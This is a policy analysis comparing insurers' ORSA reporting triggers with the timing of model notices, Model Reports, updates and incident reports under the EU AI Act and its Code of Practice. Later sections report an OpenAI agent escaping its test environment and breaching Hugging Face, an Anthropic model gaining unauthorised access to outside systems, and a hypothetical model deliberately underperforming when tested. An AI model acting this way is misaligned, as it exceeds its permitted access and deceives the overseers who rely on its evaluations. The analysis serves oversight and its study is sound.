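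Insurers had argued against any supervisory statement. Insurance Europe's *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021) pointed out that Solvency II already contained most of the requirements. It also argued that the pandemic was not a new risk in itself, because it affected insurers through risks they already faced, such as falling share prices. It warned that common guidance could make ORSAs worse if companies concentrated on satisfying it and paid less attention to their own specific risks.

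Insurance Europe was largely right about the law, since Article 45 already covered any significant change, whatever its cause. The Actuarial Association of Europe agreed that the duty existed and did not expect EIOPA's approach to affect insurers much, though it added that the pandemic would be a material change for many of them. But insurers may not recognise when the duty applies. EIOPA tried to address this in its draft, but in the final statement it mostly left the judgement to insurers.

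Insurance Europe's objection to "internally set solvency limits" is less convincing. In its draft, EIOPA expected insurers to plan protective measures when their ratio fell below limits they had set themselves. The federation replied that such limits had no basis in the Solvency II Regulation and that EIOPA should refer to the SCR instead. But an insurer that waited for the SCR would start planning only when it already had to notify its supervisor of a breach. In the invented example, the company's own limit gave it €44 million of room to act. EIOPA kept the reference to a solvency target set by the insurer.

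The actuaries wanted a clearer threshold and asked how an insurer should establish that its regular ORSA had failed to anticipate the effects of COVID-19. They asked whether it should check if the earlier scenarios had included a pandemic, or compare the earlier projections with what had happened. A company whose last ORSA included a mild epidemic would pass the first test but fail the second if its real losses were five times the projected ones. The second test seems better because it measures how far the old report differs from the facts. EIOPA's final statement dropped the passage that had prompted the question and did not choose between the tests.

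The actuaries also noticed a conflict between speed and coverage. EIOPA wanted most insurers to analyse at least three years ahead and to review a long list of internal limits and indicators. The actuaries' association replied that a minimum period might contradict the flexibility EIOPA allowed for non-regular ORSAs, and that a short update might not cover every item on the list. EIOPA kept both expectations in the final version and left companies to decide how much they could leave out of a partial assessment.

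The statement came too late to speed up the response to the first shock. By July 2021, sixteen months after the lockdowns began, every insurer on a yearly cycle should have reached at least one regular ORSA. In its announcement, *Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), EIOPA said it expected that most insurers had captured the pandemic in their ORSA by then. The statement may be more useful in future, since EIOPA made its recommendations applicable to similar situations.

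### How many insurers performed one

No Europe-wide count of non-regular ORSAs during the pandemic has been found. EIOPA expected that most insurers had covered the pandemic by July 2021, but that includes those that waited for their regular ORSA. EIOPA based its impact assessment on input from the consultation, in which it asked whether its approach would help insurers but not how many had performed an extra ORSA. BaFin's article on the first German reports gives no number either.

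The best evidence on how often insurers submit non-regular ORSAs predates the pandemic. In 2017, when most German insurers had submitted two or three ORSA reports, BaFin had received only "a relatively small number" of ad hoc ones. It listed their submission among the weak spots in insurers' practice, which suggests that it had expected more. In *How insurers can get stress tests right* (2020), BaFin said it planned to monitor whether the pandemic would lead to an increase.

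The number of non-regular ORSAs may have been low in 2016 and 2017 because most insurers had no significant change to report. Even in 2020, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Newsletter* (2020), Irish insurers had entered the crisis with capital well above the requirements, and their solvency had generally remained robust. Such an insurer could conclude in good faith from its solvency ratio that it didn't need a new ORSA. But the Irish supervisor also warned that the full effects on insurers might take months or years to appear. An insurer that judged significance by its capital in the spring of 2020 would have missed any effects that reached its accounts later.

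The quality of the stress tests gives more reason for doubt. Like EIOPA, BaFin expects insurers to use earlier tests to judge whether their risk profile has materially changed. But in spot checks, BaFin found that insurers very often tested one factor at a time, such as share prices or interest rates, and rarely combined market risks with underwriting risks. Some did not vary the severity. Many tests had no material effect on the figures the insurer was watching, and in many cases the insurer did not evaluate the results at all. The pandemic hit investments, claims and sales together. An insurer that compared it with an earlier test of a mild fall in share prices alone could easily have underestimated the change and seen no need for a new ORSA.

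Supervisors have difficulty finding such cases because they mostly work from the reports they receive. For example, the review described in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Insurance Newsletter* (2021) was a desk-based study of ORSA reports from the insurers with the greatest potential impact. Supervisors can identify poor reports this way, but they can't easily identify an insurer that should have written an extra report and didn't. The Belgian figures would not help either, because the supervisor there asked every insurer for an ORSA, including those that would never have started one themselves.

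Insurers' experience therefore shows only that, when companies apply triggers to themselves, at least some respond to a large public shock within months, before their next scheduled report. Nobody can calculate from the published evidence what share of significant changes leads to a non-regular ORSA, and BaFin's remarks from 2017 suggest that the share may be low when no crisis is in the news. This gap is serious for AI because a developer may be the first to learn that its model has become more capable, and its supervisor may have no outside sign that a report is due.

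A fairly easy remedy would be to make companies record each time they considered an extra assessment and decided against it, with the reasons. BaFin already collects the results of non-regular ORSAs that insurers start and then abandon. A supervisor that also collected these records could compare the decisions of similar companies after the same event, and ask why one insurer reassessed its risks when another with the same kind of investments did not.

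## Assessing and reporting an AI model before release

Insurers must judge whether a change is significant enough to require an extra ORSA. Developers that have signed the Code have less room for judgement when they release a new model, because the release is publicly visible and they must fully assess the model's risks first. Before the release, they must also have told the Commission about the upcoming model, confirmed their Framework and written the Model Report.

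### The notice to the Commission

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25-operation threshold for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Because this is a legal duty, it also applies to developers that haven't signed the Code.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total computing power for training before the large pre-training run, the main round of training that builds a model's general abilities. Developers can do this because they set aside computing power before they start training. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to send the notice. The Commission can therefore hear about a model before it is trained, many months before release.

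The notice should give the estimated amount of computing, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer worked it out. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold doesn't have to send a notice, but it should keep track of its computing in case later training takes the model above the threshold.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model isn't among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. It has to support the argument with what it knows about the model's capabilities, including forecasts. It can't rely on promised safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the company.

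### The Framework and the full assessment

Under the Code, a signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks after the notice and at least two weeks before release. The two-week limit matters only if the signatory sent the notice less than six weeks before release, for example because extra training near the end of development pushed the model over the threshold. A company that already has a Framework for earlier models presumably only needs to make sure it covers the new one.

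Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment before release. The signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one with tests and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It can reuse any part of its earlier assessments of the model that is still valid.

A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the Code includes no waiting period in which the AI Office could object to that judgement. It also sets no minimum length for the assessment, so a company in a hurry may be tempted to shorten it.

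### When the Model Report has to arrive

A company must assess a model before releasing it, but may send its Model Report to the AI Office on the day of release. Measure 7.7 requires only that the AI Office have access to the report "by the time" of release, so the AI Office may have no chance to read it before the public starts using the model.

The report can also come later. Samwald and colleagues allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain:

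- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' advice played a part
- any information the AI Office needs to understand how the model changes systemic risk more widely, such as a new training method that makes capable models much cheaper to build

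The interim report can leave out the model description, test results, sample answers, details of the safeguards and reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office may therefore have the company's argument without most of the supporting evidence for up to three weeks while people are already using the model.

The company can't use those three weeks to finish the assessment, which must be complete before release. Commitment 7 also requires the company to create the Model Report before release, so on a strict reading it can delay only the delivery. But a company with a finished report would have little reason to hold it back, so in practice the delay probably gives staff time to finish writing. The Code doesn't specify how the AI Office should judge good faith or whether a company must ask for the delay in advance.

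For a model released on Monday 1 March 2027, the latest possible dates are as follows.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Company confirms the Framework | Two weeks before release | 15 February |
| AI Office gets access to the Framework | Five business days after confirmation | 22 February |
| Company completes the full assessment | Before release | Before 1 March |
| AI Office gets the Model Report | By release | 1 March |
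| AI Office gets a delayed Model Report | 15 business days after release | 22 March |

The Framework would usually be due much sooner. If the company estimated its computing on 1 September 2026, before training began, and sent the notice on the last permitted day, 15 September, it would have to confirm the Framework by 13 October. The February date would apply only if the company sent the notice on or after 18 January.

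A drawback of tying the first Model Report to release is that the company does not have to send it when the assessment is finished. If the company finished the assessment on 15 January, the AI Office could wait more than six weeks for the results, whereas an insurer must deliver its ORSA within two weeks of finishing it. If the company decided that the model was too dangerous to release, the report would never be due, so the AI Office could hear least about the models that most worried their developers.

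The ORSA rules don't require an insurer to send its supervisor a report before it starts selling a new kind of policy. The closest requirement is that the insurer consider a major decision through the ORSA beforehand, for which an estimate based on the last assessment is enough. The Code requires a full assessment and a report before a model is released. The stricter requirement seems reasonable, because a developer can't get back copies of a model that people have downloaded, whereas an insurer can stop selling a product it regrets.

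### New models and changed models

The release deadlines depend on what counts as a new model, and a model's name doesn't determine whether it is new. According to the European Commission, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release.

For example, a company might release a model as version 4, train it further to write better code, and release the result as version 4.5. Under the guidelines these are one model, even if version 4.5 is far more capable. If the company built version 5 from a new pre-training run, that would be a new model with its own notice and release date.

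Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. As a rough test, that company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original did. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit would be 10^25. A company that can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took should use a third of the legal threshold for a systemic-risk model, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might be that large yet.

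The law firm Orrick stresses in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the one-third test never applies to the original developer. That company could double the computing used on a model and still have the same model. The Code would still require an assessment before a signatory released a deliberate change that undermines its safety case, but the developer wouldn't have to send a new notice. The more developers improve their models through further training instead of new pre-training runs, the less early warning the Commission gets from Article 52(1).

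The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Models that only the company uses

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release. METR estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

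Models that AI companies use internally can be riskier than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run these models with fewer safeguards and more access, such as permission to change code or start training runs. It therefore matters whether reporting deadlines count from the first internal use or from the public release.

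On the narrow reading, the obligations start at public release. Article 3(63) of the AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the obligations apply once a model is on the market. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts "into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reads the definitions this way and calls the result a structural loophole.

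Pistillo gives arguments for a broader reading. The most persuasive also relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent could be such a system. Since a model usually needs software and permissions around it to do useful work, this reading would cover most internal use. Another argument is that if the Act covers internal AI systems in general, it would be odd to exempt those built on the most capable models.

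A still broader argument is that any use of the model in the developer's own business counts as placing it on the market. Pistillo concedes that this argument may not prevail because it could erase most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

Another sentence in Recital 97 is a problem for both broad arguments. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines apply the converse, counting a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this test. Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It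 to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

The Commission's position looks like the best guide for now, but much depends on what "essential" means. A model that decides which customers' accounts to close would probably count, because it affects the customers' rights, but one that a few researchers use to try out ideas probably wouldn't. A model that writes most of the code for the company's public chatbot is harder to classify. The company might need the model to keep the product going at its current pace, but its engineers could in principle write the code themselves.

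The answer can move the deadline by months. Suppose the company in the earlier example had used its model for essential work in the EU from 1 December 2026. On the Commission's reading, the model would already have been on the market in December, so the Model Report would have been due then. On the narrow reading, it would be due on 1 March 2027.

Even under the narrow reading, the AI Office gets some information. The Article 52(1) notice can come before training starts. Signatories to the Code also commit to running lighter tests throughout development, and to continuing to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Model Report must later describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. Kwon and Casper note that until the report arrives, the main document on internal models is the Framework, which describes procedures only at a high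 level.

According to Kwon and Casper, California's and New York's AI safety laws instead call for quarterly summaries about internal use, whether or not the company ever releases the model. But the laws leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and neither provides for independent checks of the summaries. With a similar rule in the EU, the AI Office would at least know when to expect news about unreleased models.

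In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. These incidents made it more urgent to settle whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

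The OpenAI case is difficult for the broad reading. Testing a model before release is close to the research and development that Article 3(63) excludes, and according to 虎嗅网, OpenAI didn't intend to release this model. If OpenAI had released it later, the Commission could have argued that the risk duties covered the model's whole life from pre-training onwards, but that argument has no basis for a model that never goes on the market.

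### Late and missing safety documents

Most of what outsiders know about reporting delays comes from system cards, also called model cards, which are public documents describing a developer's tests and safeguards for a model. They overlap with Model Reports but differ in purpose and audience. A Model Report goes to the AI Office, normally without redactions, and includes material that companies may not want to publish, such as their plans for developing the model over the next six months.

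In 2025, several developers published system cards late or not at all. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

All three releases came before the AI Act's obligations began on 2 August 2025, so none broke the Code's deadlines. Google's delay was about the maximum the Code now allows, but the Code would also have required an interim report. xAI's delay was longer. OpenAI's reason would not have been enough by itself for a model above the computing threshold, because the company would have had to persuade the Commission and meet its obligations in the meantime.

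System cards have become a poor guide to whether companies meet the EU deadlines. A developer can send the AI Office a complete Model Report on time but publish its card late, or publish a polished card on release day and send the report three weeks later. A company can also publish a card for a model it holds back from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The names are also confusing, because Anthropic has a public web page called "Model Report".

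The Code doesn't require anyone to publish the date a Model Report arrived, so outsiders can't calculate how many reports have been late or how often the AI Office has allowed the 15-day delay. The AI Office's known complaint in 2026 was about content. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information.

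### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

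The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, didn't tell Euractiv which companies had received them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of recipients in the dozens, and 虎嗅网 put it at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

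According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen in October described requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". It isn't clear whether she meant the August letters or later ones to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. A Model Report or its updates should cover all three subjects. The AI Office may have wanted more detail than the reports contained, or may have been writing to companies that hadn't sent any. Nobody has published the letters or the answers, so it's impossible to tell.

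Requests for information help with timing mainly because the AI Office can send one at any time, without waiting for a release or for a developer to decide that something has changed. Insurance supervisors could similarly ask for extra information during the pandemic. But the Office must know enough to ask the right question, and the answer still comes from the company. The European Commission also prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and keeps its formal powers for when these aren't enough.

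The AI Office has also begun to seek information from other people. Mätzler reports that it has launched a complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a whistleblower tool, which the Code's drafters had called for in their statement on the Future of Life Institute website. An employee who knows that a company relies on a powerful model it hasn't reported can now tell the AI Office directly, even if the model hasn't been released and may never be.

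## Updating the Model Report after release

The Model Report due at release covers the model as it is that day. Customers may use the model for years afterwards, while the developer adds tools to it and outsiders discover what else it can do. For every model that has a report, Measure 7.6 of the Code sets a trigger for updating it. Each company's most capable models also have a six-month update schedule.

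### A weakened argument as the trigger

A company must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable. It can't wait for proof that the justification is wrong, or for someone to suffer harm. But the Code doesn't define "materially", so the company has to judge how much weaker the justification must become before an update is required.

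Suppose a company tests its model on a set of hacking tasks. Under its Framework, the next risk tier starts at a success rate of 50%, and the company keeps a safety margin of 15 percentage points, so it accepts the risk up to 35%. The model scored 20% at release, but scores 33% after the company gives it a tool for running code. It would be safer to update the report, because Samwald and colleagues list a material change in capabilities as an example of a ground for updating. The company might still argue that its justification holds, since the score is just within its limit.

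### Five grounds for an update

The Code gives five examples of grounds for an update. One is that a condition listed in the company's own report has occurred, since the report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A company that relies on a filter to block questions about nerve agents might list the discovery of a reliable way around the filter. If someone then publishes a method that works on most attempts, the company has to update its report. The AI Office has the same list, so it can ask why if no update follows. A company can avoid this ground more easily if it lists few conditions or words them vaguely.

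Another ground for an update is a change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (tendencies such as deceiving users) or its affordances (the tools and access it has). The change may come from further training, or from letting the model compute for longer. For example, a company might have tested a model that spent two minutes on each answer, and later let customers pay for ten hours of computation per answer. The model can then try many approaches and check its own work, so it may solve problems that it failed in the tests. Adding a web browser or the ability to run code can have a similar effect. The ground includes changes that "will" happen, so the company has to consider a new tool before launching it.

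Customers can make a model riskier by using it differently. If a company assessed its model as a writing assistant, and electricity suppliers later build it into the software that controls their networks, the same mistake by the model could have much worse consequences. The company's assumptions about how people would use the model are then out of date, even if it has changed nothing.

Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those that involve a similar model. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a rival's model helps criminals attack a hospital, a company with a similarly capable model has to consider whether its own could do the same. The trigger therefore depends only partly on the company's own monitoring, since the company can learn of a rival's incident from the news.

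Finally, the evidence behind the report can become less reliable. The Code mentions developments that undermine the tests' "external validity", which is how well their results predict behaviour outside the test environment. Researchers might find that a model recognises when it is being tested and deliberately performs worse. Its low hacking score would then be weak evidence of what it could do for a customer. A much better testing method can also be grounds for an update, even before anyone has used it to find a problem.

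### How a developer would notice

The trigger depends on what the signatory knows, so it works only if the signatory keeps checking the model. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluations. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must justify their choice of trigger points for these evaluations in their Frameworks.

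A company might set the following trigger points:

- once a month
- each time the computation used in training doubles
- at the end of each stage of development
- before it gives more people access to the model
- before it raises the limit on computation per answer or adds a tool

The final Code gives no numbers for any of these. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggested testing during training after every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute. Under the final Code, a company could test after every ten-fold increase instead, if it can justify that choice to the AI Office.

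If the hacking score jumps in a light test, the company must test more widely or more deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment. It can run light tests often because they need few resources. But an automated hacking test won't reveal that electricity suppliers have started to depend on the model, or that the test itself has become too easy to fool.

To find out about changes like these, the company must monitor the model after release, as Measure 3.5 requires. The Code's examples include collecting users' feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also analyse how customers use it. It can't do this with copies that people have downloaded, so for those it depends more on what others report.

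The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If they find a problem, the company normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. The AI Office could therefore read about the problem roughly six weeks after the company did, even if the company hasn't finished its update. This is one of the few limits on the reporting lag that are outside the company's control. The limit doesn't apply to a risk if the company has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, because it then doesn't have to provide the access.

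### How long an update may take

When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the changed model available. If an update is needed for any other reason, it "should be completed within a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of that reason. In both cases, the company must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days after the update has received the company's internal approvals.

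For example, a company that wants to add a web browser to its model on Monday 7 June 2027 must have finished updating its Model Report by then. If it gave its final approval on Friday 4 June, it would have until Friday 11 June to send the updated report to the AI Office. Customers could use the browser for four days before the AI Office saw the new assessment. The company may delay sending it by up to 15 business days, on the same conditions as for a first report.

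Now suppose the company adds nothing, but on 7 June users discover a trick that makes the model as capable as the browser would have. The public already has the new capability, and the company has no fixed date for completing the update. The AI Office might hear about the change in July or in October. Measure 7.6 doesn't require the company to tell the AI Office that it has started an update.

This difference has a practical reason, since nobody can postpone a discovery and a fixed deadline might lead to hasty work. The company also has to keep the risk acceptable in the meantime, if necessary by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. Still, the Code is least strict about timing when users are already exposed to the risk. A short notice within a few days, followed by the full update, would inform the AI Office sooner without rushing the assessment.

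Each update also requires a full risk assessment, although the developer may reuse earlier work that is still valid. Insurers, by contrast, may limit a non-regular ORSA to the areas that have changed. A full assessment makes the report more complete, but requiring one probably also makes the developer slower to conclude that the report needs updating.

### The six-month update

A model can become riskier without any single event that calls for an update to the Model Report. Suppose the company in the hacking example improves its model every month, and each improvement adds two percentage points to the score. No single improvement looks material, but after six months the score has risen from 20% to 32%, close to the company's limit of 35%.

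A schedule can catch this kind of gradual change. If a model is "amongst" a company's most capable models on the market, the company must provide the AI Office with an updated Model Report at least every six months. The period presumably restarts with each update, so a company that updates the report in June for another reason would have until December. The company doesn't have to provide the scheduled update if:

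- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
- for every risk it has identified, the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model

The exception for unchanged models saves companies from sending the same report twice, but it leaves unclear what counts as a change in capabilities. The third draft gave "further elicitation" (finding better ways to bring out what a model can already do) as one way for capabilities to change, but the final Code omits that example. If users discover instructions that double the hacking score of an otherwise identical model, a company might claim that the model's capabilities haven't changed. The trigger should still apply, because the discovery shows that earlier tests underestimated the model, but the company would then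 only have to act within a "reasonable" time.

The exception for an upcoming release avoids two reports in quick succession, but it is less clear what happens if the release is delayed. A company might skip an update due on 1 July because it planned to release a better model on 20 July, and then postpone the release until October. On a literal reading, the exception would no longer apply and the update would be overdue, but the Code doesn't set a new deadline.

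To use the exception for similarly safe models, a company must compare its model with a reference model that it knows in detail. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment and have a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The company's model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raise no materially different risk scenarios. A developer's best model will usually outscore its older ones, so it will seldom qualify by comparison with them. The exception is more useful to a company whose best model is less capable than one that another developer has made available for download, if the company knows enough about that model to assess it fully.

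### A new top model every four months

The six-month schedule may never apply to a developer that replaces its best model quickly. Suppose a company releases model A on 1 January 2027, model B on 1 May and model C on 1 September, each more capable than the last. On 1 July, six months after A's release, B is already the company's best model, and the company has to decide whether A is still "amongst" its most capable models.

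If only the best model counts, the company doesn't have to make a scheduled update for A. If it keeps releasing models at the same pace, it will never have to make one for B or C either. If the two best models count, an update for A is due on 1 July unless A hasn't changed. C's release is two months away, too far off to exempt the company. The plural "models" suggests that more than one can qualify, but the Code doesn't specify how many.

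On either reading, the AI Office would receive a new Model Report every four months, more often than the schedule requires, and the reports would cover the most capable models. The result would be similar if the company had made B by training A further. The Commission would then treat A and B as one model, and the company would have to update the report before releasing the improved version.

The AI Office's information about model A could, however, become outdated. Many customers may keep using the model because it is cheaper or because they have built products around it. On the narrow reading, only the trigger would then require an update, and the company's staff would probably be focusing more on B and C. The Code could address this by applying the schedule to every model still in wide use, whatever its rank, though this would mean more reports. As written, the schedule matters most for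 a company that keeps one leading model on the market for a long time and changes it gradually.

### How the interval changed during drafting

The second draft of the Code included the six-month interval, the third omitted it, and the final version restored it in a narrower form. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, five weeks after the first, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

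| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule for models in use | New assessment at least every six months | None | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Trigger | Major change of circumstances, or major doubts about earlier results | Material change in the risk landscape that materially weakens the case for accepting the risk | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker |
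| Time allowed after the trigger | Not specified | Not specified | Before release of a deliberate change, otherwise a "reasonable" time |
| First report on a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) proposed, as a possible target, that companies repeat all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier, and half of those relevant to lower tiers, every six months. The schedule also applied to models that companies used only internally. Separately, companies would check every six months whether their Framework was still adequate.

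Some of those affected objected to six-monthly reports on the Framework. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that these reports were not based on risk and would take safety engineers away from more useful work. It proposed that companies update their Model Reports when they considered it necessary because of "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

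The third draft largely followed this approach. It replaced the fixed cycle with triggers so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work", and explained that some readers had understood the second draft to require a new Model Report every six months. The final Code brought the interval back, but it has no notes on the changes to explain why. The drafters may have wanted a fallback for companies that fail to notice a trigger. The exceptions suggest that they still took the complaint about unnecessary reports seriously.

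The final trigger is also easier to meet in one respect. Under the third draft, a company needed reason to believe that the risk landscape had materially changed and that this change weakened its case. Under the final Code, it needs reason to believe only that its case has been weakened, whatever the cause. However, the list of example grounds no longer includes information from internal use, even though a company's own staff may be the first to see what a model can do.

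Another change makes it harder to check how companies apply the trigger. The third draft required an updated report to explain, where applicable, why the company had concluded that nothing material had changed and that no further assessment was necessary. The AI Office could have compared these explanations across companies. The final Code requires a list of changes to the report but not this explanation. Companies must still record "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision not to update should count as a key decision, but the AI Office would have to know to request the record.

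### Compared with the ORSA trigger

The position paper's proposal would have made the Code's trigger very similar to the one for insurers. An insurer must perform a new ORSA when the risk profile of the whole company changes significantly. Under the final Code, a signatory must update a report when its argument about one model weakens, even if the risk stays the same. For example, if researchers show that a test greatly underestimates what models can do, the model's report is no longer reliable, although the model is no more dangerous than before. Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive doesn't mention this situation, but BaFin raised a similar issue during the pandemic when it told insurers to consider whether their earlier assessments had turned out to be inadequate.

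A trigger based on the company's argument could help insurers too. The insurer with most of its customers in one river valley might have written in its ORSA that its capital was sufficient because a severe flood was likely only once in a century. That argument would fail as soon as a new official map showed that such a flood was likely once in 30 years.

The Code's trigger is narrower than the ORSA's, which makes it easier to identify the report that needs updating, but developers can miss risks that arise from several models together. A developer might have one model write code, a second check it and a third approve it. Each Model Report could remain sound even if all three models tended to miss the same mistakes. An ORSA covers the whole insurer, so it should include combined effects like this. The Code allows signatories to write a single report for several models when they can't explain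 the assessment of one without referring to another, but doesn't require it.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

A serious incident is a ground for updating the Model Report, but the company must also report the incident separately and much faster. Under Measure 9.3, the time allowed for the first report depends on the type of harm and is counted from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Insurers have a similar duty to notify their supervisor at once of a capital shortfall.

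| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

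The deadlines also apply if the company only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm. They allow less time for a cyberattack than for a death, perhaps because an attack may still be spreading and the authorities may be able to stop it. The third draft adapted the system from the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

The first report must describe what happened, the harm, the model's involvement and the company's response, as far as the company knows. The root cause analysis can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. An incident counts as resolved when the company has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks.

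For example, if a company learns on 3 June that attackers used its model in a serious breach, its first report is due by 8 June. If it sends that report on 8 June, the next is due by 6 July. If it resolves the incident on 20 July, the final report is due by 18 September. The updated Model Report, which should explain whether the model is still safe enough to keep on the market, has no deadline of its own. The AI Office could therefore receive two or three reports about the incident before a new assessment of the model.

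These deadlines avoid the main problem with a "reasonable" time because the company must report what it knows within days and can investigate afterwards. But the deadlines apply only to incidents in which harm has occurred, so they don't cover a test that shows a sudden jump in a model's ability to design weapons, however serious the result.

### When the AI Office should have heard about Hugging Face

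An unreleased OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face, covered in July by dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026), shows how much the timing of a report depends on which event triggers it. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had first seen models escaping their closed test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue.

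If these escapes harmed nobody outside OpenAI, they were near misses. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss, but after a serious incident, companies have to include what they know about related near misses in their report on it.

The escapes could still have required OpenAI to update a Model Report. A near miss with one model is grounds for updating the report on a similar one. If OpenAI had a model on the EU market with much the same capabilities and tendencies, it should have considered in May whether its case for that model still held. This duty would have applied even if the AI Act didn't cover the unreleased model. But OpenAI would have had a "reasonable" time to finish the update, which might easily have extended past July. And if the unreleased model was much more capable than anything on the market, it wouldn't have counted as similar, so the AI Office might have had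 no right to hear about the escapes.

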